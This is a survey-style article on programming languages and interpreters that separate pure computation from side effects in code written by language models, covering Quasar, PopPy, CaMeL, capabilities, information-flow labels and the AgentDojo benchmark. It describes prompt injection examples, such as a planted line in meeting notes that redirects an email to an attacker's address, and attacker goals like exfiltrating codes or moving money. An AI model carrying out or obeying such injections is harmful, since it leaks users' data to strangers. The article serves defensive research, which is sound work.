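# Programming languages for code written by language models: separating pure computation from side effects

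## Side effects in code written by language models

A language model acts on the world through tools, which are functions that do things like search a mailbox, query a database or send a message. The model writes a tool call as text, and ordinary software runs the tool. A *code action* is a program that a language model writes to carry out a task, with tool calls inside it. Developers mostly have models write these programs in Python, JavaScript or Unix shell, where any line can compute a value, change something outside the program, or do both. Since 2025, several research groups and companies have built languages and interpreters that separate computation from side effects, to let software check what a program may do to the world so that safety does not depend on the model that wrote it.

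Programming-language researchers proposed separating pure computation from side effects long before language models wrote programs. A model may follow instructions that a stranger hid in a document, call functions that don't exist, or misunderstand the request, and often no person reads the program before it runs.

### From tool calls to programs

In conventional tool calling, the model issues its calls as separate messages. *Code Mode*, a 2025 post by Varda and Pai on the blog of the network company Cloudflare, describes how this works. The developer gives the model a description of each tool. To use one, the model outputs a special marker and then a short message with the tool's name and arguments in JSON, a text format for names and values. The software around the model (the harness) pauses the model, runs the tool and feeds the result back as more text. Every result therefore passes through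 the model, even when the model only needs to copy it into the next call.

Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the documentation of a code-action feature for the company's Claude models, gives the example of checking 20 employees against their budgets. With separate calls this takes 20 trips through the model and fills its context, the text it can take into account at one time, with thousands of expense lines. A single program can do the same work:

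```python
over = []
for person in staff:
    if sum(get_expenses(person)) > get_budget(person):
        over.append(person)
```

The model reads only the final list. *QUASAR* (Mell, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the language of the same name, divides such a program into *internal code*, which only computes (here the loop, the sum and the comparison), and *external calls*, which invoke a tool or another model (here `get_expenses` and `get_budget`).

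In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported early evidence that this format helps. They gave 17 models 82 tasks that typically needed several tools, and had each model act through Python, JSON or plain text. The best model, a GPT-4 version from November 2023, solved 74.4% of the tasks in Python, 53.7% in text and 52.4% in JSON, and it needed about two fewer turns with Python. On tasks that needed a single call, most models did about as well or somewhat better in Python. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from loops, conditions and stored intermediate results. Varda and Pai prefer another explanation, that models have seen enormous amounts of real code in training but only a small, contrived set of tool calls. The single-call results support this weakly, and more for open-source models than for commercial ones.

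Those models are long out of date. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with 14 models from November 2024 to July 2026, using 309 entries from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark that checks whether a model calls the right function with the right arguments. Eleven of the 14 models did at least as well with Python as with JSON, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.8% with Python, up from 72.2% with JSON. Three older OpenAI models scored between 19.7 and 26.9 points lower with Python because they wrote the escape characters for a line break instead of an actual line break, which made the scripts fail.

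Contrary to the usual argument for code, Python did 14.1 points worse than JSON on average in the benchmark's categories with several independent calls, partly because of the same three models. But in a separate test with 7 to 48 independent calls per task, 13 of the 14 models did as well or better with Python. Claude Sonnet 5 started to drop JSON calls at around 70 calls, while its Python scripts still made all 100. The tools only recorded their arguments and contacted no service, so all of these results measure how well models write calls, not how well they finish tasks.

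Cost probably explains the spread of code actions better than accuracy. In Anthropic's internal evaluations, code actions cut billed input tokens (the pieces of text that providers charge for) by about 38% on a benchmark with 75 tools, with no change in accuracy. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service conversations with only one or two calls per turn, they raised the cost by about 8%. The saving is largest where there are many tools. Carey reports in *Code Mode*, a later Cloudflare post with the same title, that fully describing the more than 2,500 operations in the company's API takes 1.17 million tokens, while two tools that accept code cover the same operations in about 1,000.

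The format is now a standard product feature. Cloudflare's *Code mode for MCP server portals* (2026) describes it as the default on all of the company's gateways for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting tools to models. OpenAI introduced a JavaScript version with GPT-5.6.

### Pure functions and side effects

A *pure function*, in the definition that Stephen Diehl's *Exotic Programming Ideas, Part 3 (Effect Systems)* takes from functional programming, is a unit of code whose return value depends only on its inputs and which has no observable effect except returning that value. This one picks the newest file from a list:

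```python
def latest(files):
    by_date = lambda f: f.date
    newest = max(files, key=by_date)
    return newest
```

A *side effect* is anything a program does beyond computing its result, such as sending a message, writing a file or calling another model. The next function has one:

```python
def latest(files):
    newest = max(files, key=lambda f: f.date)
    upload(newest)
    return newest
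```

Both versions return the same file for the same list, but the one with `upload` also copies the file to somebody's server. Programs call both versions with the same line, `notes = latest(files)`, and that line doesn't show which one will run.

The definition has some borderline cases. Any computation moves data around in memory, but this does not count as a side effect because a program cannot observe it from within the language. Failure is less clear. An empty list makes both functions above stop with an error. Koka, a research language from Microsoft that Diehl uses for his examples, treats possible errors and possible endless loops as effects. Reading a file is not pure either, because the result depends on what the disk holds at that moment. This last case matters a good deal for code actions, since reading is how hostile text gets into a program.

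A harness can safely run pure code twice, run it in a different order or discard the result, but rerunning code that sends an email may send it twice. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling*, the documentation of its JavaScript feature, advises developers to design tools so that a retry does not repeat an unsafe side effect. For actions that write data or need approval, it recommends by default that the model call the tool directly instead of through a program, "to preserve a clear authorization boundary". This is sensible, but it gives up much of what makes code actions attractive, at least for tasks that end in an action.

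In ordinary code, it is difficult to tell pure computation from side effects. In Python, importing a module runs the code in that module, and even reading a field such as `f.date` can run a function. In the shell, `sort notes.txt` prints the sorted lines, but `sort -o notes.txt notes.txt` overwrites the file. According to *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026), agents such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, typically match shell commands against text patterns, ask the user for approval, or both. Permission rules based on such patterns have missed actions they were meant to block, because the same action can be written in many ways.

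Such agents usually add a *sandbox*, in which the operating system cuts a program off from the network or from most of the disk. A sandbox's rules apply however a command is written, but they are coarse. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a firm that must never send one customer's data to another. The program legitimately needs to read both customers' files and send messages, so a rule about access to files and networks cannot express this restriction.

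### Drawing the boundary

One remedy is to run the program in an interpreter that lets it reach the outside only through a list of external calls. OpenAI runs each generated program in a fresh copy of V8, a JavaScript engine, without network access, a general file system or the means to install packages or start other programs. The program can use only the tools that the developer enabled for the request. In Cloudflare's version, the general functions for network access produce an error, and the program instead receives "bindings", live objects that each represent one tool server. The supervising software keeps the access keys outside the sandbox, so the generated code cannot leak them, as Varda and Pai point out.

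A binding is a practical example of a *capability*, an unforgeable program value that gives any code holding it permission to use a resource. A file name or web address, by contrast, is just text. Any program can write down the name of a secret file, so another mechanism has to decide whether to open it. With capabilities, a program that has not received the object for a file cannot express a request to open it.

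The list of calls limits which tools a program can use, but not how it uses them. If `send_email` is on the list, the program can send anything to anyone unless a further rule restricts it. Such a rule, called a *policy*, specifies which external calls a program may make and with which data.

Types can also mark the boundary. A type normally describes data, such as whether a value is a number or text, but in a language with effect types it also records what a function may do. Diehl shows a Koka function that squares a number and has the type `total int`, which means that it returns an integer and has no effects. A function that prints to the screen has the effect `console` in its type, and so does every function that calls it. The compiler infers these effects from the code and rejects a program whose effects exceed those in its declared type. Types can also track capabilities, which lets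 the compiler determine which resources a piece of code can reach. These are *static checks*, made before the program runs. An interpreter that inspects each external call as it comes up makes a *runtime check*, and earlier calls may already have changed something by then.

*Labels* follow data through a program, which simple effect types and simple lists of tools do not. A label is a mark on a value that records who may see the value or which sources influenced it. When a program joins two pieces of text, the result receives the labels of both. A policy can then refer to labels, for example by permitting an email only if every recipient may read every source of its contents. Every step of the internal code has to pass labels on, because if one step drops a label, later steps lose that information. This is a practical reason for the separation that Mell and colleagues propose. People annotate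 the few external calls, and the interpreter carries the labels through the code between them.

These approaches can be freely combined, and each has a *trusted base*, which consists of the compiler, interpreter, libraries and tools that must be correct for the guarantee to hold. For example, if the function that implements `send_email` also saves a copy in a public archive, the types and labels in the calling program won't show this.

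These techniques predate language models. In 1988, John Lucassen and David Gifford published a type system that records effects. During the 1990s, Haskell began using monads, a construction from mathematics, to mark input and output in its types. The language E, from the end of that decade, gave programs access to resources only through references to objects, which serve as capabilities. Labels go back to computer security research in the 1970s.

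### An email task with three faults

The following task is an invented illustration, and it stays the same for each language and interpreter so that their guarantees can be set side by side. A user asks an assistant: "Email Bob the notes of our last meeting." The model writes this program:

```python
files = search_files("meeting notes")
notes = max(files, key=lambda f: f.date)
question = "What is Bob's email address?"
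address = ask_model(question, notes.text)
send_email(to=address, attachment=notes)
```

The external calls are `search_files`, `ask_model` and `send_email`, and the rest is internal code. `ask_model` passes the text of the notes to a *quarantined model*, a language model that reads untrusted data and cannot call tools.

*Prompt injection* is text planted in data that a model reads, in order to make the model follow someone else's instructions. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) explains that it works because language models operate on text and have no formal way to tell instructions from data. Suppose somebody with access to the notes adds a line telling the reader to give a different address for Bob. The quarantined model returns the attacker's address, and the program sends the notes there. The quarantine worked as designed, since the model that read the hostile text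 called no tool and the program ran exactly the steps the user wanted, but the address was wrong. *AgentDojo* anticipated this gap in designs that isolate the models which read untrusted data, giving the example of a hotel listing with text that makes the model recommend that hotel every time.

A *hallucinated call* is a call that uses a function, package or argument the model made up. Suppose the program's second line is `notes = most_recent(files)`, but `most_recent` does not exist. Python raises an error only when it reaches that line, after the search has run. This is harmless here. But if the model adds a sixth line that calls another made-up function, `mark_as_sent(notes)`, the program fails after sending the email, and a harness that reruns the whole program will send the email twice.

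**The wrong file.** The newest file that matches the search contains notes from a budget meeting that Bob did not attend. Every function in the code exists, and the address is correct. The assistant is allowed to search the files and write to Bob, and Bob is allowed to read the notes. The mistake is in the second line, which is a pure computation, and it is a mistake only because the result is not what the user meant.

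### The AgentDojo benchmark

Much of the evidence on these systems comes from one benchmark, AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs. It simulates an office worker's software, such as a mailbox, a calendar and a bank account, filled with invented data. Agents carry out tasks from four suites, using tools that read and change this data.

| Suite | Subject of the tools | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Pairs |
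|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | Email, calendar, cloud drive | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | Team messages, web pages, files | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | Flights, hotels, restaurants, car rental | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | Transfers, statements | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |

A user task is a legitimate request, such as paying the bill in a particular file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same suite, which gives 629 test cases in the first version. For each pair, the attack text is placed where an outsider could plausibly put it and the agent will read it during the user task, such as in the body of an email or on a web page.

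Small programs score each run instead of a language model, because text that hijacks the agent might also hijack a model acting as judge. For each user task, one program inspects the agent's answer and compares the simulated data before and after the run. A similar program checks whether the attacker's goal was achieved. *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when there is no attack. *Utility under attack* is the share of pairs in which the agent solves the user task and does nothing for the attacker. The *targeted attack success rate* is the share of pairs in which the attacker's goal is achieved in full. A low attack success rate means little without the utility figures, because an agent that never does anything would have a rate of zero.

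The model scores in the original paper are out of date, but one of its experiments helps show where to draw the boundary. Debenedetti and colleagues had the model choose the tools required for the task before the agent read any data, and it could use no others. This reduced the success rate of attacks against GPT-4o to 7.5%. Many user tasks only require reading data, while the attacker needs to write it, so restricting the tools is enough to prevent the attack. In 17% of the test cases, however, the tools required for the user's task are also sufficient for the attack. The same is true of the email task, which requires `send_email`, the only tool the attacker needs. A defence for such cases has to check the data in the call or where that data came from.

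AgentDojo covers the three faults unevenly. The paper's example injection tasks mostly ask for a separate action, such as mailing a security code to the attacker, which is less subtle than quietly altering an address. A made-up function and a wrong file both lower the utility score, which does not distinguish between them. Debenedetti and colleagues warn that it is extremely easy to build a defence that stops any one fixed attack, and they designed the benchmark so that researchers could add attacks aimed at a particular defence. A low attack success rate on the standard texts is therefore weaker evidence than a low rate against an attacker who knows the system.

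AgentDojo is still widely used, but it has changed since 2024. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) reports tests of 13 models on the same four suites, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 pairs of user and injection tasks, up from 629 in the first version. Percentages from papers that used different versions of the benchmark, or different subsets of its tasks, are therefore only roughly comparable.

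## Quasar separates internal code from external calls

Quasar builds the division between internal code and external calls into the language. A Quasar program can only compute, except when it calls Python functions that a developer has supplied. The designers, most of them at the University of Pennsylvania, released a first version in June 2025 and a revised one with new experiments in 2026. They argue that besides helping with labels, the division makes it easier to ask the user for permission and to run slow calls at the same time, both of which are difficult to add to Python.

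### How a program runs

A Quasar program is a list of statements followed by the variable to return. Each statement defines one variable, which cannot change afterwards, through one of eight operations:

| Operation | Value it gives the variable |
|---|---|
| `prim c` | A constant, such as `True` or `"drink"` |
| `x` | The value of another variable |
| `(x1, ..., xn)` | A tuple, which is a fixed group of values |
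| `proj i x` | Item number `i` of a tuple |
| `f x` | The result of the external function `f` |
| `if x block1 block2` | The result of one of two blocks |
| `fold w x block` | The result of running a block on each item of the list `w`, starting from `x` |
| `?S` | A placeholder for an external call that is still running |

A block is a smaller program inside the main one. A fold carries a running result from one item of a list to the next, as when adding a column of numbers. No operation writes a file, opens a network connection or imports a module, so a program can do these things only through external functions that a developer has provided.

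The interpreter runs a program by rewriting it until only the result remains. It keeps the current text of the program and a set of the external calls it has started. Internal rules simplify the text by replacing one variable name with another, taking an item out of a tuple, replacing an `if` with the right block once the condition is known, and unrolling a fold once the list is known. These rules have no effect outside the program, apart from using processor time. A single external rule handles calls. As soon as a call's arguments are known, the interpreter starts the function, adds the call to the set and writes a placeholder into the text. When the function returns, its result replaces the placeholder.

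The designers' main example is a program that finds out whether a picture contains an alcoholic drink. In Python notation it looks roughly like this:

```python
drinks = image.find("drink")
found = False
for d in drinks:
    if d.simple_query(q) == "yes":
        found = True
return found
```

Here `find` runs an object detector, `simple_query` puts a question to a model that can read images, and `q` stands for the text "Does this have alcohol?". At first only `image.find("drink")` has known arguments, so the interpreter starts it, and the set of pending calls has one member. Suppose the detector returns two regions of the picture, `patch1` and `patch2`. The list is now known, and an internal rule unrolls the loop:

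```python
found = False
if patch1.simple_query(q) == "yes":
    found = True
if patch2.simple_query(q) == "yes":
    found = True
return found
```

Python would wait for the first answer before it asked the second question. Quasar starts both calls, since the arguments of both are known. If the answers are "no" and "yes", the program becomes:

```python
found = False
if "no" == "yes":
    found = True
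if "yes" == "yes":
    found = True
return found
```

The internal rules then reduce this to `return True`. The interpreter resolves an `if` condition before it starts any call in the branches, so running code early cannot trigger an action on a branch the program does not take.

### Why the order of rewriting does not matter

Running statements out of order is safe only if every order leads to the same outcome. Computer scientists call this property *confluence*. The proof for this style of execution comes from Mell, Kallas and colleagues (2024), in *Opportunistically Parallel Lambda Calculus*, who defined a minimal language with external calls. Suppose that a rewrite at place *a* turns program *p* into *p₁*, and a different rewrite at place *b* turns it into *p₂*. Then both can reach a common program *p₁₂* by making the rewrite they have not yet made:

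*p* →ₐ *p₁* →ᵦ *p₁₂*  and  *p* →ᵦ *p₂* →ₐ *p₁₂*

Almost every rule replaces a single statement with zero or more new ones, so two rewrites at different places change separate parts of the text. The exception is the rule that renames variables, which Mell and colleagues check separately. Variables never change after they are defined, so no rewrite can alter a value that another one uses. The proof also requires a way to identify the same call in two different runs, so each statement has a label that records its origin. For example, the second statement generated from statement 3 is always labeled 3,2, regardless of the order of the rewrites.

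External calls may return random results, so the proof fixes what each labelled call returns, for example heads for a particular coin flip. It shows that the order of evaluation then makes no difference. A program that finishes makes the same external calls as it would if run line by line.

A program that never finishes can make more external calls in the out-of-order interpreter than in Python. If the first line loops forever and the second prints a word, the out-of-order interpreter prints the word, but Python never does. In a code action, the second line might instead make a payment that Python would never reach.

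The proof assumes that an external call's behaviour depends only on its arguments. This is reasonable when the call asks a vision model about a given picture, but false when it reads a file that another call may have just changed.

### Translating Python into Quasar

Models have seen no Quasar in training, and its raw form does not look like code a person would write. In the 2025 implementation, the call `image.find("drink")` becomes `('call', (79,), 77, (76, 78))`, which applies function 77 to values 76 and 78 and stores the result as 79. The model therefore writes in a subset of Python, and ordinary software translates that into Quasar.

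*A Fast, Reliable, and Secure Programming Language for LLM Agents* (Mell, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared this with three alternatives on 1,000 tasks from GQA, a set of questions about everyday pictures. The last column is the product of the other two, so a program that failed counts as a wrong answer.

| How the program was produced | Ran without error | Correct, of those that ran | Correct, of all tasks |
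|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes unrestricted Python | 99.7% | 70.6% | 70.4% |
| Model writes restricted Python, software translates it | 90.6% | 70.6% | 64.0% |
| Model writes restricted Python, a model translates it | 35.4% | 61.3% | 21.7% |
| Model writes Quasar directly | 28.3% | 60.8% | 17.2% |

Mell and colleagues describe the accuracy of the translated programs as comparable to Python's, which is true of the programs that ran, but over all tasks the restriction lowered accuracy by about six percentage points. The failures occurred when models used Python features outside the subset. A harness could return the error to the model and ask for another program, which would probably recover part of the loss but require another model call.

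Most of the translator's work is removing assignments that may or may not happen, since a Quasar variable has only one definition. In the drink program, `found` changes only if the condition holds. The translator turns the two outcomes into small functions that each return a value:

```python
found0 = False
def then_case():
    return True
def else_case():
    return found0
found1 = then_case() if cond else else_case()
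```

Quasar turns a `for` loop into a fold whose running result contains every variable that the loop might update. The 2026 version of Quasar adapts a translator from PopPy, a related system for ordinary Python workflows (Mell, Jia and colleagues, 2026). In PopPy, internal code can raise an error but cannot catch one. If internal code could catch errors, the interpreter would have to wait for each call to succeed before determining where the program continues, so it could not run ahead.

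Python also supplies the basic operations, which makes the boundary between internal code and external calls a little less clear. Quasar's formal grammar has no addition or comparison, so a program can use `==` only as an external function. The 2024 calculus likewise treats adding two numbers as an external call with exactly one possible result. A developer therefore has to separate harmless Python functions from real tools, or users would have to approve every comparison. PopPy's library contains annotations for 28 operators and 336 methods of Python's basic immutable data types. Such annotations are part of the trusted base, along with the translator, the interpreter and the tools.

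### Asking for approval in batches

A developer can allow certain external functions in advance and have the interpreter ask the user about the rest. A simple Python harness would stop at each call to ask. Quasar's interpreter collects calls first:

1. It rewrites the program as far as it can, waiting for all calls in progress to return.
2. When it can go no further, it gathers every call whose arguments are known.
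3. It shows the user the whole batch. If the user refuses, the program ends.
4. If the user approves, it starts all the calls in the batch at the same time and returns to step 1.

The drink program then needs two approvals instead of the three needed in Python, because one approval covers both questions about the picture. Calls in a batch also run in parallel, which saves time. It could save more, but the interpreter can't propose the next calls until the slowest call in the batch finishes. When no approvals are required, Quasar can start each call as soon as its arguments are known.

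The 2026 evaluation used programs that GPT-5 wrote for 1,000 GQA tasks and all four AgentDojo suites. The AgentDojo programs came from CaMeL, a secure assistant that has a model write Python. The table shows the average reductions compared with Python and includes the 2025 results, which covered only GQA.

| Measure | Benchmark | Year | Reduction, all tasks | Tasks that can improve | Reduction on those |
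|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approvals | GQA | 2025 | 22% | 42% | 52% |
| Approvals | GQA | 2026 | 26% | 50% | 53% |
| Approvals | AgentDojo | 2026 | 26% | 57% | 44% |
| Running time | GQA | 2025 | 16% | 41% | 42% |
| Running time | GQA | 2026 | 18% | 49% | 37% |
| Running time | AgentDojo | 2026 | 27% | 38% | 54% |

In their 2025 summary, Mell and colleagues gave only the larger figures, 52% fewer approvals and 42% less time "when possible". The overall reductions were less than half as large, because in most tasks each call needed the result of the one before. Results also varied widely between tasks. In 2026, the overall reduction in approvals on GQA averaged 26%, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points.

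In one row of the table, a 54% reduction on 38% of the AgentDojo tasks would give about 21% overall, but the designers report 27%. They excluded programs that ran in 0.1 seconds or less in Python, so the percentages may refer to different sets of programs.

Quasar helps far more on tasks with many external calls. Another test used 80 tasks from BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark in which each question comes with about 100 documents and the answer requires combining several of them. The program held the documents as variables and passed selected pieces to a smaller model, GPT-5-nano. Quasar reduced approvals by 97% and running time by 93%.

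The time savings are useful, but the approval figures depend on a rather artificial comparison. On GQA, the external calls only run models on a picture, so a user would have little reason to refuse them. On BrowseComp-Plus, a program calls the smaller model repeatedly. Few developers would ask the user to approve each call when they could allow the function once, in advance, which a Python harness can also do. AgentDojo is the most relevant benchmark because its tools send messages and move money, and there the overall reduction in approvals was 26%.

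All the 2026 comparisons also exclude programs that failed to translate or run, but include programs that gave wrong answers. When a program breaks halfway, the user has to approve calls for both that program and its replacement, and these figures don't count the extra approval requests.

### Fewer interruptions and better decisions

The designers present batching as an improvement in security. Part of this claim follows from the language, because internal code cannot act on the world. Every action passes through an external call, where a person or a policy can stop it. A program cannot hide an upload inside a harmless-looking function, as the second version of `latest` did in the introduction, unless the upload is part of a tool or library function that the developer supplied.

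The other part of the claim is that users will respond better to requests when there are fewer of them. The Quasar experiments did not test this, since they counted interactions and involved no users. Some evidence comes from Claude Code, where users face similar requests. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. In a controlled study, 1,053 paid testers worked through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic had an interest in the result because it was promoting an automatic checker that replaces these prompts, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in an environment made for the study, with nothing of their own at risk.

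The decline over a session supports Quasar's approach, since users who see fewer prompts should tire of them less. But even at the start of a session, testers approved the dangerous command about five times out of six, so fatigue explains only part of the problem. Batching also makes each request longer, and it is unclear how carefully users read a batch of 40 calls that they can approve with one click.

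Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. People reject plans for many reasons other than danger, so this rate doesn't show that they judge better when they see more of a task at once. A Quasar batch also differs from a plan because it contains only the calls that happen to be ready, which may come from distant parts of the program, and leaves out everything that depends on their results. Mell and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that users may not understand the calls they are asked to approve.

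Isolation probably helps more than batching does when users grant permissions in advance. As of June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow an interpreter such as Python, and therefore everything that Python can do. In Quasar, permission to run internal code covers only computation, so `send_email` still needs its own permission.

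### External calls that affect each other

The confluence proof breaks down when one external call changes something that another one reads. Consider two lines that save a text and read it back:

```python
save_file("notes.txt", text)
copy = read_file("notes.txt")
```

Neither call uses the other's result. Quasar lets a call start once its arguments are known, so the interpreter can run the second line first and return the old contents of the file. The same problem can destroy data. If a program emails a stored file and then deletes it, the interpreter may delete the file first.

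The 2026 timing tests could not have revealed such a fault. To compare the languages fairly, the designers recorded the result and duration of every external call and replayed them for both Python and Quasar. A read that ran too early would still have received the recorded result.

Mell and colleagues had already proposed a remedy in the 2024 calculus, which is to turn the required order into a dependency between values. Each function that touches the disk takes a handle, an extra value that stands for the state of the disk, and returns a new one:

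```python
disk = save_file(disk, "notes.txt", text)
disk, copy = read_file(disk, "notes.txt")
```

The second call now needs the handle from the first and has to wait for it. Other functions can split a handle in two and rejoin the halves, which lets two reads overlap while a later write waits for both. This works only if somebody notices that the calls interact and defines the functions accordingly, which a model writing ordinary Python will not do unprompted.

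PopPy moves this work to the people who supply the tools, who mark each external function as `@sequential`, `@readonly` or `@unordered`. PopPy treats unmarked functions as sequential. When the interpreter finds an external call, it queues the call under the control of a small piece of code called a concurrency controller. Each controller receives one signal from the previous call in the original program when all earlier sequential calls have finished, and another when all earlier read-only calls have also finished.

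A sequential call waits for both signals. A read-only call waits only for the first, so several reads can run together. An unordered call starts as soon as its arguments are available. If `save_file` is sequential and `read_file` is read-only, the read waits for the save, as in Python.

The controllers have to decide while the program runs because you often can't tell earlier what a line of Python will do. For example, `x += y` modifies the existing object if `x` is a list when the line runs, but creates a new one if `x` is a tuple.

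According to Mell and colleagues, PopPy guarantees that a program makes the same sequence of external calls as in standard Python, except for changes of order that the annotations allow. If a developer wrongly annotates `read_file` as unordered, the program may read the old file again without violating this guarantee. The default is a sensible protection against missing annotations, but it doesn't protect against incorrect ones.

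Most of the speedup remains despite these precautions. Mell and colleagues tested PopPy on 35 workflows, all of which spent well under 1% of their time in internal code. On the five workflows written by people, PopPy made the internal code about 70 times slower but finished the whole task 3.9 times faster on average, because it overlapped the model calls. It cut a search for arithmetic expressions from 271 seconds to 40. The average speedup across all 35 workflows was 1.8 times, which implies about 1.6 times for the 30 written by models. Those 30 programs are shorter, and many are chains of calls with little to overlap.

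Enforcing an order also makes it harder to batch approvals. Quasar's published approval algorithm collects only calls that can start immediately. If a program sends two emails and the first call passes a handle to the second, the second can't start until the first email has gone out, so the user has to approve them separately. The calls that most need approval are often the ones that change something, and a careful developer would put those in order. A queue like PopPy's might help, because a harness could show the user a call that is complete but still waiting its turn.

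### Refusing a later batch

When a user refuses a batch, Quasar ends the program. The calls in earlier batches have already run, and the algorithm has no step that reverses them. A Python program that stops for approval at each call doesn't reverse earlier calls either, but it leaves a simpler state because only the calls before the refused one have run.

With Quasar this is no longer true. Suppose the email program from the introduction ends with one more line:

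```python
close_reminder("Send Bob the notes")
```

The argument to `close_reminder` is a constant, so the call is ready immediately and runs in the first batch with `search_files`. Two batches later, the user notices a strange address and refuses to send the email. The program ends with the reminder closed but the email unsent. Python would have stopped before reaching the reminder. Passing a handle from `send_email` to `close_reminder` would prevent this, as would PopPy's sequential default, as long as the user's refusal also stops the calls still waiting in the queue.

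Errors can have the same result. PopPy ends the program when an external call fails, and by then an unordered call from later in the program may already have run. If a harness responds to a refusal or an error by asking the model for a new program, it should tell the model which calls have completed, because the line where the first program stopped is not enough to determine this.

### The email task in Quasar

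The original email program needs a small change before translation. Its second line passes a function to `max`, and a model that keeps to function calls, assignments, `if` and `for` would write a loop instead:

```python
notes = files[0]
for f in files:
    if f.date > notes.date:
        notes = f
```

The translator turns the loop into a fold with `notes` as the running result. `ask_model` needs the file that `search_files` found, and `send_email` needs the address from `ask_model`, so each batch contains a single tool call. The user therefore gets three approval requests, the same number as with Python. Allowing the search and the quarantined model in advance would leave only the important request, the one for `send_email`, but this saving comes from the list of permissions, not from batching.

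If the notes contain a prompt injection, the quarantined model returns the attacker's address and the interpreter requests approval to send the notes there. The request contains the actual address, because a call cannot start until its arguments are known, so a user who remembers Bob's address can stop the attack. But the request does not show that the address came from the notes, because the algorithm checks which function a program calls and with what arguments, and does not record where the arguments came from.

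The made-up function `most_recent` is easier to catch. In the 2024 calculus, a program is valid only if every name in it has a definition, and software can check this without running the program. An implementation with this check would reject `most_recent(files)` before the search runs and `mark_as_sent(notes)` before the email goes out. A made-up method such as `files.most_recent()` is harder to detect in advance because, in Python, the methods available on `files` depend on the type of object the search returns.

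Quasar does not prevent the wrong file from being sent. If the developer has designed the last request well, it includes the attachment's name, and the user may notice that the notes come from the budget meeting.

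## CaMeL tracks where each value came from

CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") records where the arguments of a call came from, which Quasar does not do. Edoardo Debenedetti and his co-authors presented the system in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind. A model writes the whole program before the system reads any untrusted data, and a special interpreter then tags every value in the program with its origin.

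### The dual-model pattern

CaMeL builds on a design that the programmer Simon Willison proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). He assumed that nobody can reliably stop a model from obeying instructions in the text it reads, and looked for an assistant that would be safe anyway. In his design, a *privileged model* takes the user's requests and can call tools, while a separate *quarantined model* handles emails, web pages and other untrusted text. Ordinary software, which he calls the controller, carries data between them.

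Suppose the user asks for a summary of the latest email:

1. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`.
2. It tells the controller to have the quarantined model summarise `$VAR1` and to store the answer as `$VAR2`.
3. It tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

The privileged model sees only the names of the variables, so instructions in the email can't reach it. Willison allowed one exception, for when the quarantined model sorts a text into one of a few fixed categories. The controller can then check that the answer is one of those categories and pass it to the privileged model.

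As in the email task, injected text can change the arguments of the assistant's calls but not which calls it makes. Debenedetti and his co-authors showed this with a similar request, where an attacker could change both Bob's address and the name of the document to send. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) accepted that this was a flaw in his own design and that he hadn't known about it.

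### Programs, tags and policies

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a complete program from the user's request in a restricted version of Python. The interpreter parses the program into a syntax tree and evaluates it piece by piece, so it handles every operation itself. The program calls the quarantined model like any other function and specifies the form of the answer, such as an email address. This prevents the quarantined model from returning a paragraph of instructions, but the model can still return the wrong address.

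The division also helps with privacy, because the company that runs the privileged model sees only the request, not the emails or files. Reading data is easier than planning, so a smaller model on the user's own computer could serve as the quarantined model.

Every value in the program carries two tags (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). *Sources* records where the value came from, and *Readers* records who may see it. CaMeL's designers call these tags capabilities, but they work like labels, because a program gains no permission by holding a tagged value.

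The tags on a tool's output can differ from field to field. A calendar event, for example, may be visible only to the user and the people invited. Its description is trusted if the user wrote it and untrusted if someone else did.

When a program computes a value *z* from *x* and *y*, the tags combine according to a standard rule, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, set out for agents:

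sources(*z*) = sources(*x*) ∪ sources(*y*)  
readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

The result has all the sources of both inputs, but only people who may read both inputs may read it.

A policy in CaMeL is a Python function for a specific tool. Just before calling the tool, the interpreter passes the arguments and their tags to the policy, which allows or denies the call and returns a reason. For instance, the policy for changing a password allows the call only if the new password came from a trusted source.

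### The email task in CaMeL

Suppose that the user shares the meeting notes with Bob and a colleague, Ann, and that all three can edit them. When the program reaches `send_email`, the tags look like this:

| Value | Sources | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| `question` | The program itself | Anyone |
| `notes` | The file store; the user, Ann and Bob as possible writers | The user, Ann, Bob |
| `address` | The sources of `question` and `notes` | The user, Ann, Bob |

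A reasonable policy for `send_email` would allow a recipient whose address comes from a trusted source, or one who may already read the attachment:

```python
def email_policy(to, attachment):
    if is_trusted(to):
        return Allowed()
    if to in readers(attachment):
        return Allowed()
    return Denied("Unknown recipient")
```

Without an attack, the quarantined model returns Bob's address. The address is untrusted because it came from the notes, but Bob is one of the attachment's permitted readers, so the program sends the email without asking anyone for approval.

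If an injection in the notes makes the quarantined model return an outside address, both conditions fail and the interpreter blocks the email. The system can then ask the user, and use the tags to explain that the address came from a shared file.

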